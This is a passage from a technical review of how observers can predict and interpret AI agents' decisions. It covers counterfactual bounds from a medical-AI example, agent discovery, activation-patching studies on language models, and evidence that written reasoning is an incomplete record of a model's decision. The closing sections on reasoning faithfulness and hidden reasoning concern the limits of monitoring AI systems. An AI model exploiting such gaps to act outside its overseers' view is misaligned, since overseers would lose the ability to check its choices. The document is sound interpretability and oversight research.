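Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem using a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Y is 1 if the patient ends up healthy, and Z is 1 if the patient has high blood pressure. The AI is grounded, and its world model contains five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't see.

Now suppose that the AI has to treat patients who are all taking a drug that raises blood pressure, which amounts to do(Z=1). The table shows which treatments would leave each type healthy, according to two possible world models:

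| Type | Natural blood pressure | Works at natural blood pressure (both models) | Works under do(Z=1), model A | Works under do(Z=1), model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | Low | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | Low | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | High | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Low | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

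The models give the same outcomes for every patient at their natural blood pressure, so they predict identical data. They differ on what would happen to types 2, 3 and 5 if their blood pressure rose. Under do(Z=1), an AI with model A expects 80% of patients to be healthy with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 40% with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 0.

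### Bounding the preference gap

The observer doesn't know that the AI has one of these two models, and so has to consider every model that fits the data. The calculation splits the patients into two groups.

The drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already high. In the data, treatment 1 leaves all of them healthy and treatment 0 leaves half. They therefore contribute 0.4 to the expected utility of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0.

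Nobody has seen the other 60% with high blood pressure. The AI might expect a treatment to work for all of them or for none, so this group could add anything from 0 to 0.6 to each treatment's expected utility.

| | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The lowest possible preference gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the lowest in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The data do narrow the possibilities, because without them either gap could be as low as −1. No analysis of the same data could raise the −0.4 bound, since model B produces that gap.

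These bounds show what is possible but not how likely it is. An AI that considered models A and B equally likely would average them, expecting 0.6 from treatment 1 and 0.5 from treatment 0. The bounds allow both this AI and one that is sure of model B, but they don't show which is more likely.

### How common the new condition has to be

Theorem 1 applies the same reasoning to any set of decisions and to agents that see some context c, such as a patient's symptoms, before choosing. In the data on decision d, let p be the share of cases with both c and z, m the average utility in those cases, and q the share of cases without z. Let p*, m* and q* be the same quantities for another decision, d*. An agent is weakly predictable after do(Z=z) if and only if some pair of decisions satisfies:

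(m × p) ÷ (p + q) > (m* × p* + q*) ÷ (p* + q*)

The left side is the lowest expected utility of d that any grounded model allows, and the right side is the highest expected utility of d*. The observer can rule out a decision when its best case is worse than another decision's worst case.

If the decisions don't affect how common c and z are, the condition simplifies to:

(m − m*) × p > q

The right side is the share of cases in which the new condition did not occur naturally, and these are the cases the observer knows nothing about. The more often the condition occurs by itself, the fewer of them there are. The table keeps the two success rates for patients with naturally high blood pressure at 100% and 50% and changes only how common those patients are:

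| Patients with naturally high blood pressure | Possible gap in favour of treatment 1 | Can the observer rule out treatment 0? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.4 to 0.8 | No |
| 60% | −0.1 to 0.7 | No |
| 70% | 0.05 to 0.65 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.35 to 0.55 | Yes |

The switch comes at two thirds. If the condition occurs naturally in half of cases or fewer, the observer can never rule anything out, even if one treatment always works for those patients and the other never does. So from one environment alone, the theorem gives definite predictions only about conditions that already occurred in most cases.

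A detailed context makes prediction even harder. Suppose 70% of patients have high blood pressure and the AI also sees whether they have headaches. If 20% of patients have both, and the success rates are again 100% and 50%, the left side is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, well below the 0.3 on the right. Raising blood pressure might give headaches to patients who don't have them now, and the AI might expect those patients to respond differently.

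### Several environments and vaguer changes

Data from more than one environment can help. Suppose the change will raise every patient's blood pressure and put them all on a salty diet, and only 20% of patients in the original data have both. The range for each treatment is then 0.8 wide.

Suppose a second clinic has put all its patients on the diet, and 90% of them have developed high blood pressure. That clinic's data give a range only 0.1 wide. Theorem 2 lets the observer take the lower limit for one decision from one environment and the upper limit for another decision from a different environment, so extra environments never make the bounds worse. But the agent has to be grounded in all of them, which is a stronger assumption than being grounded in one.

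The observer and the AI may know that something will change but not how. For instance, they may know only that patients at a new hospital get high blood pressure for different reasons. Theorem 3 shows that the observer can then learn nothing about the AI's choice from its past behaviour, and that the gap between any two decisions can be as low as −1.

For example, if only types 3 and 5 in the table of patient types have high blood pressure in the new hospital, an AI with model A would expect treatment 1 to heal all patients with high blood pressure and treatment 0 to heal none of them. An AI with model B would expect the opposite.

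Knowing how common high blood pressure is in the new hospital restores some information. In another of Bellot and colleagues' examples, the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have high blood pressure, for unknown reasons. For those patients, the lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 is about −0.56, compared with −0.4 when a drug raises everybody's blood pressure. Their formula gives −1 as the lowest gap in favour of treatment 0, but they warn that it does not always give the tightest possible bound. Counting the patient types directly gives −0.89. With either figure, the AI could choose either treatment.

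### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer may also want to know whether an agent thinks its decisions are unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues define unfairness and harm using counterfactuals in the agent's world model.

One test of fairness takes how well members of one group would have done as members of another and subtracts how well they actually did. The agent intends to be fair if it thinks this difference is always zero. Suppose 60% of the women who receive a treatment recover. The agent might think that all of these women, or none of them, would have recovered had they been men, so the difference could be anything from −0.6 to 0.4.

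The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero. Behaviour therefore can't show either that an agent intends to be unfair or that it is close to being fair.

Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, which is the effect of changing a person's group while holding everything else fixed. Here the data do narrow the range, but only slightly, from a width of 2 to 2 minus the share of people in the relevant context. For a context that covers 20% of patients, the width is 1.8. This range also always includes zero, so the observer still can't prove that the agent thinks it discriminates.

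Harm is easier to analyse. A treatment harms a patient who isn't healthy under it but would have been under the default, which here is treatment 0. Among patients with naturally low blood pressure, each treatment leaves a third healthy. If the AI thinks the same patients would be healthy under both treatments, it thinks treatment 1 harms nobody, but if it thinks the two groups don't overlap, it thinks treatment 1 harms a third of these patients.

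Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general limits for this kind of quantity. With E₁ and E₀ as the shares of patients who are healthy under treatment 1 and treatment 0, they are:

max(0, E₀ − E₁) ≤ perceived harm of treatment 1 ≤ min(E₀, 1 − E₁)

Bellot and colleagues base their Theorem 6 on this result, but they print the limits as max(0, E₁ + E₀ − 1) and min(E₁, E₀), which are the limits on how many patients would be healthy under both treatments. For example, treatment 1 heals everyone with naturally high blood pressure, so it can't harm any of them, yet the printed formula gives a harm of 0.5. With the correct limits, behaviour still limits perceived harm from above and below.

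Further assumptions can narrow the range. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) mentions monotonicity, which here would mean that treatment 1 heals every patient whom treatment 0 would have healed. An AI that believed this would think treatment 1 harmless. An observer without such an assumption can judge each policy by its worst case within the range.

### Loosening the assumptions

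Real agents are unlikely to meet the three assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues examine what happens when each one holds only approximately. These are their lower limits for the medical AI under do(Z=1):

| Assumption | Gap in favour of treatment 1 | Gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
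| The AI pursues a proxy that matches 90% of healthy outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |

The figures in the middle row come from trying random probabilities close to the true ones, which can miss the most extreme case. An exact calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9.

The proxy row describes an AI that has learned its own concept of health. If a patient is healthy by the observer's measure, the AI has at least a 90% chance of classifying the patient as healthy too. The limits are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

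This assumption places no limit on how often the AI mistakes unhealthy patients for healthy ones. The AI might therefore think treatment 0 always succeeds, and no treatment can do better than that. So the observer could never rule out a decision on this assumption alone, even if the 90% were 100% and every patient had high blood pressure. A useful version would also have to limit the AI's mistakes about unhealthy patients.

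An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. If it reliably prefers the better option only when the gap exceeds some threshold λ, the observer has to show that the lowest gap is above λ, not just above zero. In the earlier table, a threshold of 0.1 would make the AI unpredictable when 70% of patients have naturally high blood pressure, but not when 90% do.

Knowing part of the causal graph that the AI believes in can make its choice predictable. Suppose the observer knows that the AI believes that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and health, and that neither treatment affects blood pressure. The AI must then expect patients under do(Z=1) to have the same health outcomes as patients with naturally high blood pressure. It must therefore expect 1.0 from treatment 1 and 0.5 from treatment 0, so it will choose treatment 1. This prediction requires the AI to hold these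 beliefs, and it isn't enough for them to be true.

### Mistaken agents and untried decisions

Grounding excludes the original seller, which expects to sell 80 units at $8 in a week of high demand but would sell only 55. Suppose demand is naturally high in 95% of weeks, a new railway station will make it high every week, and weekly revenue can never exceed $800. From accurate records, the shop would calculate that once the station opens, the low price will bring in an average of at least 0.95 × $500 = $475 a week and the high price at most 0.95 × $440 + 0.05 × $800 = $458, so the low price will bring in more.

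The shop would conclude that the seller can't choose the high price, but the seller would choose it because it expects $640 from that price. Violating the assumption can therefore lead to a confident but wrong prediction, and the error can't be detected from the bounds.

The observer also needs data on every decision, including those the agent rejects. Bellot and colleagues show how to calculate the effects of each decision from records of the agent's policy, by comparing cases in which the agent made different decisions in the same context. But if the agent always picks the best option, the records contain no such cases. In the medical example, it would give treatment 1 to every patient with high blood pressure.

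Without data on how those patients respond to treatment 0, the lower limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.6 and −1. The observer could then never rule out treatment 0, no matter how common high blood pressure was. The missing data would have to come from another source, such as a randomised trial or a period when the AI was still experimenting. The agent's beliefs about treatments it no longer uses would also have to stay accurate.

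The observer must also see everything the agent used to make its decisions. If the AI gave treatment 0 to patients who looked frail, and the records didn't mention frailty, treatment 0 would appear less effective than it is.

The bounds also hold only while the AI's beliefs stay fixed. An AI might instead revise its causal model as results came in, like the agents that Halpern and colleagues study. It might start with model B and give treatment 0 to patients on the new drug, then switch if fewer than 80% became healthy. The observer would need to repeat the calculation with the new data.

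### Predictions when utility is unknown

Bellot and colleagues treat the agent's utility as known and its world model as unknown. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice usually assume the reverse, that they know what people expect their actions to lead to but not how much people value the results. They have also found that some predictions are possible without recovering those values.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general way to check which predictions these are. The earlier commuter shows the idea. Past trips fit both a commuter who only values getting home and one who also gets a reward of 4.5 for boarding the bus and an offsetting penalty at the station. Whether this matters depends on the change:

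| Change | Can the observer predict the response? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bus company gives each passenger a gift worth 2 | Yes | Both commuters gain the same amount |
| One of several routes closes | Yes | The reward and penalty still cancel out on the remaining routes |
| Boarding the bus becomes twice as rewarding | No | One commuter gains 4.5 and the other gains nothing |
| The bus no longer stops at the station | No | The reward remains but the penalty disappears |

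Changes of the last kind alter the consequences of an action and resemble the interventions that Bellot and colleagues study. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that some predictions were identifiable and others were not, both in a model of firms entering and leaving a market and in a model of how farmers use land. An observer therefore has to check whether each prediction is identifiable.

Data that don't determine an answer may still narrow the range of possible answers. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues calculate the tightest possible limits on future behaviour in such models. For a single number, such as the average effect of a subsidy on welfare, the possible values form an interval. The paper also shows how to allow for limited data, whereas Bellot and colleagues assume unlimited data.

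These economic predictions depend on assumptions about noise. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that researchers use the assumed distribution of the noise twice, first to infer payoffs from past choices and then to calculate choices after the change. An error in the distribution can therefore affect the prediction at both steps.

The same approach works in games. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) aims to identify the effects of a change directly, without first identifying the players' payoffs. In the earlier example of two firms, the data don't determine the payoffs, but they still limit how firm 2 could respond to a change in the rules. If firm 1 had to enter every town and firm 2 knew this, firm 2 would enter between a third and a half of them.

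### Tests with language models

Bellot and colleagues don't use anything an AI says about its beliefs, because its statements may not match its actions. In 2026, researchers ran several experiments to test how well language models' statements match their actions. They examined whether the models choose as the bounds assume, but they did not calculate bounds like those in the medical example.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked language models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for two groups of patients but orders tests for only one group, and the patients in that group turn out to be ill more often. The model's decisions must then reflect information that its reports leave out. If the reports were its true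 beliefs, no utility function that depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill could explain these decisions.

Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in four medical settings, though they were small for the strongest models. A strong model's reported beliefs could therefore help an observer predict its decisions, but they don't fully account for those decisions.

Some models also act against beliefs they report correctly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a small model, gpt-oss-20b, walked into a wall in a simple grid world while correctly reporting that the way was blocked. These cases show that an observer can know the relevant belief and the goal and still predict the wrong action, although they were chosen as illustrations and don't show how common the problem is.

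An observer who assumes that an agent chooses almost perfectly can also misjudge its goals. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of inferring language models' preferences from their play in a game. One assumed that the models planned perfectly and almost never erred, while the other estimated their preferences and errors together. The second method did better on most measures.

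Smolin and Wilder (2026) test prediction most directly in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions, including a request for a probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They inferred a single number for the model's degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

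For the most capable models, this number explained roughly 60–90% of the variation in the answers that Smolin and Wilder held back for testing. To test predictions of unfamiliar decisions, they described equivalent choices as probability thresholds, as bets and as costs of different errors. They fitted their statistical model to two of these descriptions in two of the three areas, then predicted decisions under the third description in the third area. The predictions explained about 60–80% of the variation for the best models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

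For the best models, one reported probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers. But beliefs varied between runs of the same model. In two models Smolin and Wilder examined, about half of the variation in the probabilities reported for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to produce first. An observer who inferred a belief from one run would therefore often predict another run less well.

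These results support the idea that capable language models choose as if they had stable beliefs and responded sensibly to payoffs. The new situations changed the payoffs, the wording or the subject, but none involved an intervention on the system the language model was reasoning about. A medical AI with model A and one with model B would give the same answers about every patient at their natural blood pressure, and a single degree of belief could predict both AIs' answers equally well. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to ask about patients whose blood pressure had been changed by an intervention.

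## What do experiments and access to an agent's internals add?

By intervening on an agent, an observer can rule out many models that fit passive records equally well. Which models a test rules out depends on whether the observer changes what the agent observes, what others tell it, its incentives or its internal states.

Changing an internal state is the most direct test of a process model. Researchers can now do this with AI systems, and some of their experiments show that belief-like states affect what a system does. Even after such tests, several causal explanations may fit the same system.

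### Four things to change

| What the experimenter changes | Test on the seller | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Send it strong and weak signals at random | Whether the signal affects the price, or a hidden cause affects both |
| What others tell it | Publish a forecast that it trusts | How often it slips in its pricing |
| Its incentives | Pay its packing costs | Whether it wants profit or revenue |
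| An internal state | Set its belief directly | Whether the belief lies between the signal and the price |

Randomizing the signals would rule out the hidden market mood as an explanation for why signals and prices match. It is also the kind of check that SOM's unverified graphs still need. But it would not distinguish misreadings from slips.

A trusted forecast does separate them, since the original seller then charges the high price 80% of the time whatever its own signal. The result depends on how far the seller trusts the forecast. If it adopts a forecast of strong demand 90% of the time and otherwise relies on its own weak signal, it charges the high price 74.6% of the time. A shop that assumed complete trust would then estimate the slip rate at 25.4% instead of 20%.

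Changing an agent's incentives can help distinguish its goals from its beliefs. If someone paid the profit-seeking seller's packing costs, it would expect $500 from the low price and $440 from the high one when demand is high, and $300 and $240 when demand is low. It would therefore charge the low price, $5, every week, while the revenue-seeking seller's prices would not change. The accurate market survey in the earlier example changes only the revenue-seeking seller's prices.

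None of these three tests proves that the seller has a belief, because the seller might set the price directly from the forecast. To show that a belief links the two, an experimenter would have to change the belief while leaving every input the same.

### Finding the decisions and goals in a system

Experiments on incentives can also show which parts of a system are agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

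The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so it chooses right. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left and gives the mouse time to learn this, it chooses left.

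The procedure works with ordinary variables and with mechanism variables, which represent the rules behind them:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables. Vary one of them, and draw an arrow from it to the other if the other responds. Repeat this for every pair. The mouse's decision rule responds to changes in the ice and in the location of the cheese.
2. For each arrow between two rules, cut the first variable off from everything it affects and check whether the second rule still responds. If finding cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position matters only as a means to the cheese. Finding cheese has no further effects in the graph, so that response survives.
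3. Cut the second variable off from its own effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, its rule should stop responding to the location of the cheese.
4. Where an arrow passes both checks, label the first variable a utility and the second a decision. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

For the seller, the procedure would label price a decision and revenue a utility. These labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the graph ended at sales instead of revenue, the procedure would label sales a utility.

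Passive records are not enough because the rules never change in them. A mouse that wants cheese and a toy that always rolls right would produce the same data while the cheese stays mostly on the right. Kenton and colleagues assume experimental data and leave passive data to future work.

They prove that the procedure finds the correct graph under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions and utilities form a single connected group, and no such connection joins two agents.
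- Every agent learns of each change to the rules and responds optimally in every situation.
- An agent that is indifferent between several rules always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have rules that respond to their consequences in this way.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The first assumption fails when a person and a robot share a utility, and the procedure then treats them as one agent. It also fails when each of two agents affects only the other's payoff. One of them might still gain by adopting a rule that the other responds to, such as returning favours, but the procedure can misclassify that agent's decision as a chance variable.

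### What experiments on visible variables miss

Orujlu and colleagues call a hidden variable a context if it determines which other variables affect each other. For example, whoever is on duty at the seller's office might decide whether anyone reads the demand signal, and might also have their own way of turning a belief into a price.

Without interventions on hidden contexts, the contexts' effects on both the connections and the functions are identifiable only up to a relabelling. In a simulated retina, researchers swapped the labels of two cell types, along with the rules for each type. A statistical test found no difference in the cells' firing rates, even when the researchers fixed the voltage of a light-sensing cell.

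Hidden connections are a separate obstacle, because an intervention on one connection can reveal a difference that interventions on whole variables cannot. The two earlier methods of forecasting revenue, from the total number of customers or from new and regular customers separately, both give $500 when the price is $5 and there are 60 regular customers and 40 new ones. Both give $800 if the price changes to $8 everywhere. An experimenter who could change the price in just one multiplication would still get $800 from the first method, which has only one, but would get 8 × 60 + 5 × 40 = $680 from the second by changing the price for regular customers.

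Orujlu and colleagues also prove that the probabilities governing each part of the model are identifiable in the situations that the experiments reach, if the experimenter can set the contexts and the ordinary variables and can measure both, as well as the connections. A shop could hardly do all this to a rival, but the developer of an AI system might come closer.

### The cost of testing a rival

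A rival may treat a test as information about the tester. In the earlier discount game, suppose the seller expects no discount. The shop earns an average of $440 a week without a discount and $430 with one, so running a discount as an experiment seems to cost $10. If the seller then starts to expect discounts, it will usually charge the low price, and the most the shop can earn is $370 a week. The test then costs $10, plus $70 for every week the new expectation lasts.

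The shop wanted to study a seller that expects no discount, but the test has also led the seller to expect discounts. As with the unannounced and announced lotteries in the hiring example, a single surprise discount shows how the seller's existing rule responds, while repeated discounts give the seller time to adopt a new rule.

A strategic rival may also choose its response to influence what the tester learns. In Clifton's ultimatum game, a test offer in repeated play would reveal only the sum of the responder's dislike of unfairness and its hope of future gain. Kenton and colleagues' theorem excludes agents that use their decision rules to influence others in this way, and they leave open how to extend it to them.

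The shop could disguise its tests as ordinary behaviour, for example by choosing its discount weeks at random within its usual range. But small tests take time. If the shop published forecasts to find out whether the original or the swapped error rates are right, it would have to tell whether the price is high 80% or 90% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the swapped rates, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about 80 weeks of forecasts that the seller believes. If many of the forecasts were false, the seller would probably stop believing them before then.

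### Reading and changing an AI system's internal states

Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing a copy of an AI system that keeps no memory of the test. They can also examine and change the system's internal states. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. Researchers can record the activations from one text and insert them while the model processes another, which changes an internal state without changing the model's input.

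Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this to study how Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct represents the beliefs of characters in a story. In each story, two characters fill containers with different drinks, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

The researchers first proposed a causal model in which the language model labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, uses these labels to find a pointer to the right drink, such as "the second drink mentioned", and then looks up the drink's name.

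To test for the pointer, they used pairs of stories. In one pair, the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. In the other story, the correct answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. They copied the activations at the final token of the tea story into the model's run on the original story. If the activations contained the answer itself, the model should answer "tea". If the activations contained only the pointer, it should answer "beer", the first drink in the original story, even though that is correct for neither story.

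Copying any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer". Copying layers after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. This is good evidence for a separate pointer, because a model that only carried the answer forward would not be expected to produce "beer". Another test changed whether one character could see the other's actions. Copying the activations from layers 10 to 23 for the sentence about visibility changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen.

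These stories were simple, and the researchers tested only those the model had answered questions about correctly. The experiments show how the model represents fictional people's beliefs, which may differ from how it forms beliefs that guide its own actions.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other and have hidden memory states. They then used a linear formula to estimate, from the networks' activations, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each agent's possible states. The formula explained at least 99.2% of the variation in these probabilities. Information about each agent was in a separate part of the activations.

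They then replaced the information about one agent with information from a different sequence. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the correct prediction for the new belief. Such edits did not work well for some other simulated processes.

Representing agents separately takes fewer dimensions than representing them jointly. In one experiment, N agents needed 8N dimensions when represented separately and 9ᴺ − 1 when represented jointly, which for three agents is 24 instead of 728. This saving can disappear if one agent's actions are hidden, because an observer must then work out what both agents probably did. In one test, an ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the trained networks also used more.

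Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of data streams can be described as two agents responding to each other, so finding such a description doesn't show that two agents produced the data.

### When reading a belief doesn't give control

Even when information can be read from a network, changing that information may not change the network's actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid world. The researchers could tell from the model's activations whether it held the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy before it began to reason and about 89% after it had reasoned.

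The model's actions nevertheless became more consistent with its decoded beliefs after reasoning. The researchers estimated how much the model valued each state, then compared its action with the best one given its decoded beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.47 to 0.27 on their scale. The model's actions therefore improved without a more precise internal picture of the grid, or at least without one the researchers could decode.

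The researchers also tried to change the action by editing activations from the last 12 tokens of reasoning. These activations predicted how decided the model was, with a correlation of 0.77. But adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all of these activations with those from another decision produced the other decision's action 20.8% of the time. The edits targeted actions rather than beliefs about the grid, and other edits might work better.

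The same edit can also have different effects in different contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that makes the model more likely to answer yes to factual questions in simple contexts. For a set of questions about chakras, pushing the activations along this direction had opposite effects in an empty context and after a full conversation. A researcher who tested the direction in one context and labelled it "belief that the statement is true" could wrongly predict its effect in another.

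Training is a less precise way to change a belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten open-weight models on short reactions written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs about the self. The models' answers shifted 14 to 24 percentage points towards that belief on parts of a psychological questionnaire that the training had not covered, and their behaviour changed on unrelated tasks. This suggests that the models learned something more general than the reactions. But training changes much of a network at once, so the result doesn't show which internal state was responsible.

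### Several explanations for one network

Even complete access to a network may not yield a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They then searched it for circuits, meaning subsets of its parts and connections that could do the task alone.

They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each one as a series of logical steps. They also started with two possible algorithms and looked for them in the network. Both fitted, and there were 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network so that every intervention on the algorithm had the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks had fewer.

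The problem is worse if researchers can use any mathematical function to match a network to an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any network then matches any algorithm. They also perfectly matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for a language task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) recounts similar arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle about physical systems and computation.

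Allowing only linear functions avoids this result, but researchers must then assume that the network stores information linearly. Prakash et al. and Ehrlich et al. both used linear methods, so their findings aren't trivial matches of this kind, though both studies could have missed information stored nonlinearly.

One reply is that different circuits may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules.

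Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method of analysis instead of the words and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Mahale applied 15,840 combinations of published settings to GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a single task. About half of the combinations produced an explanation, and randomly chosen pairs of explanations disagreed 73% of the time. About 48% of the explanations placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones. The circuits also behaved differently, so Bayat Makou and colleagues' reply doesn't apply to them.

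Part of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes. Among circuits of the same size, explanations conflicted 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the methods do find real information. The two studies are compatible because one search method may keep finding versions of the same mechanism, while different methods give conflicting answers. Neither study supports treating a single circuit as the only explanation.

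Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues consider judging explanations by whether they help people predict and control a system. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a similar position, in which researchers use features found in a network without claiming that those features are its real concepts. This applies the earlier "as if" reading to an agent's internals.

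The reply is reasonable for the conditions that researchers have tested. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations which fit existing data equally well can make very different predictions about new data. The rival models of the seller are an example.

### Does written reasoning explain the decision?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can serve as a process model, with the stated beliefs and goals as its variables, only if it affects the action and no important influence on the action bypasses it.

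*The belief-action gap in language model agents* provides strong evidence that the reasoning text affects the action. The researchers combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different action, then made the model choose immediately. On average, the model gave the action from the other decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they included, and the action it had originally chosen for the grid 0.13 to 0.17.

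The model's choice could also be changed by inserting a single sentence into its reasoning that claimed its second-favourite action was correct. The model switched to that action every time if it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7 before the insertion, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time. This shows that the model responds to text in its reasoning, but an inserted claim is not the same as an argument that the model produced itself.

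There is also evidence that the text is an incomplete record. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and found that the model's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the text explicitly committed to an action, the preference had almost always settled earlier, typically by 523 tokens. The paper cites two other 2026 studies, by Boppana and colleagues and by Scalena and colleagues, that also found models settling on answers well before they finished writing.

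The reasoning may still have affected the choice. Near the start, the model gave its eventual action an average probability of only 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a random choice among four actions. The first half of the text may have helped form a preference that the second half mostly elaborated on. Researchers could test this by changing sentences at different points and comparing the effects on the final action.

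The model's stated beliefs explain even less about its changes of mind. The researchers asked it separately about six facts, such as whether it held the key. Its preferred action changed 682 times, but the accuracy of any answer changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a good action to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. An observer who modelled the agent using only those beliefs would have missed the reason for those switches.

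Written reasoning is therefore better treated as one variable in a process model than as the whole model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, so written reasoning may also become less informative.
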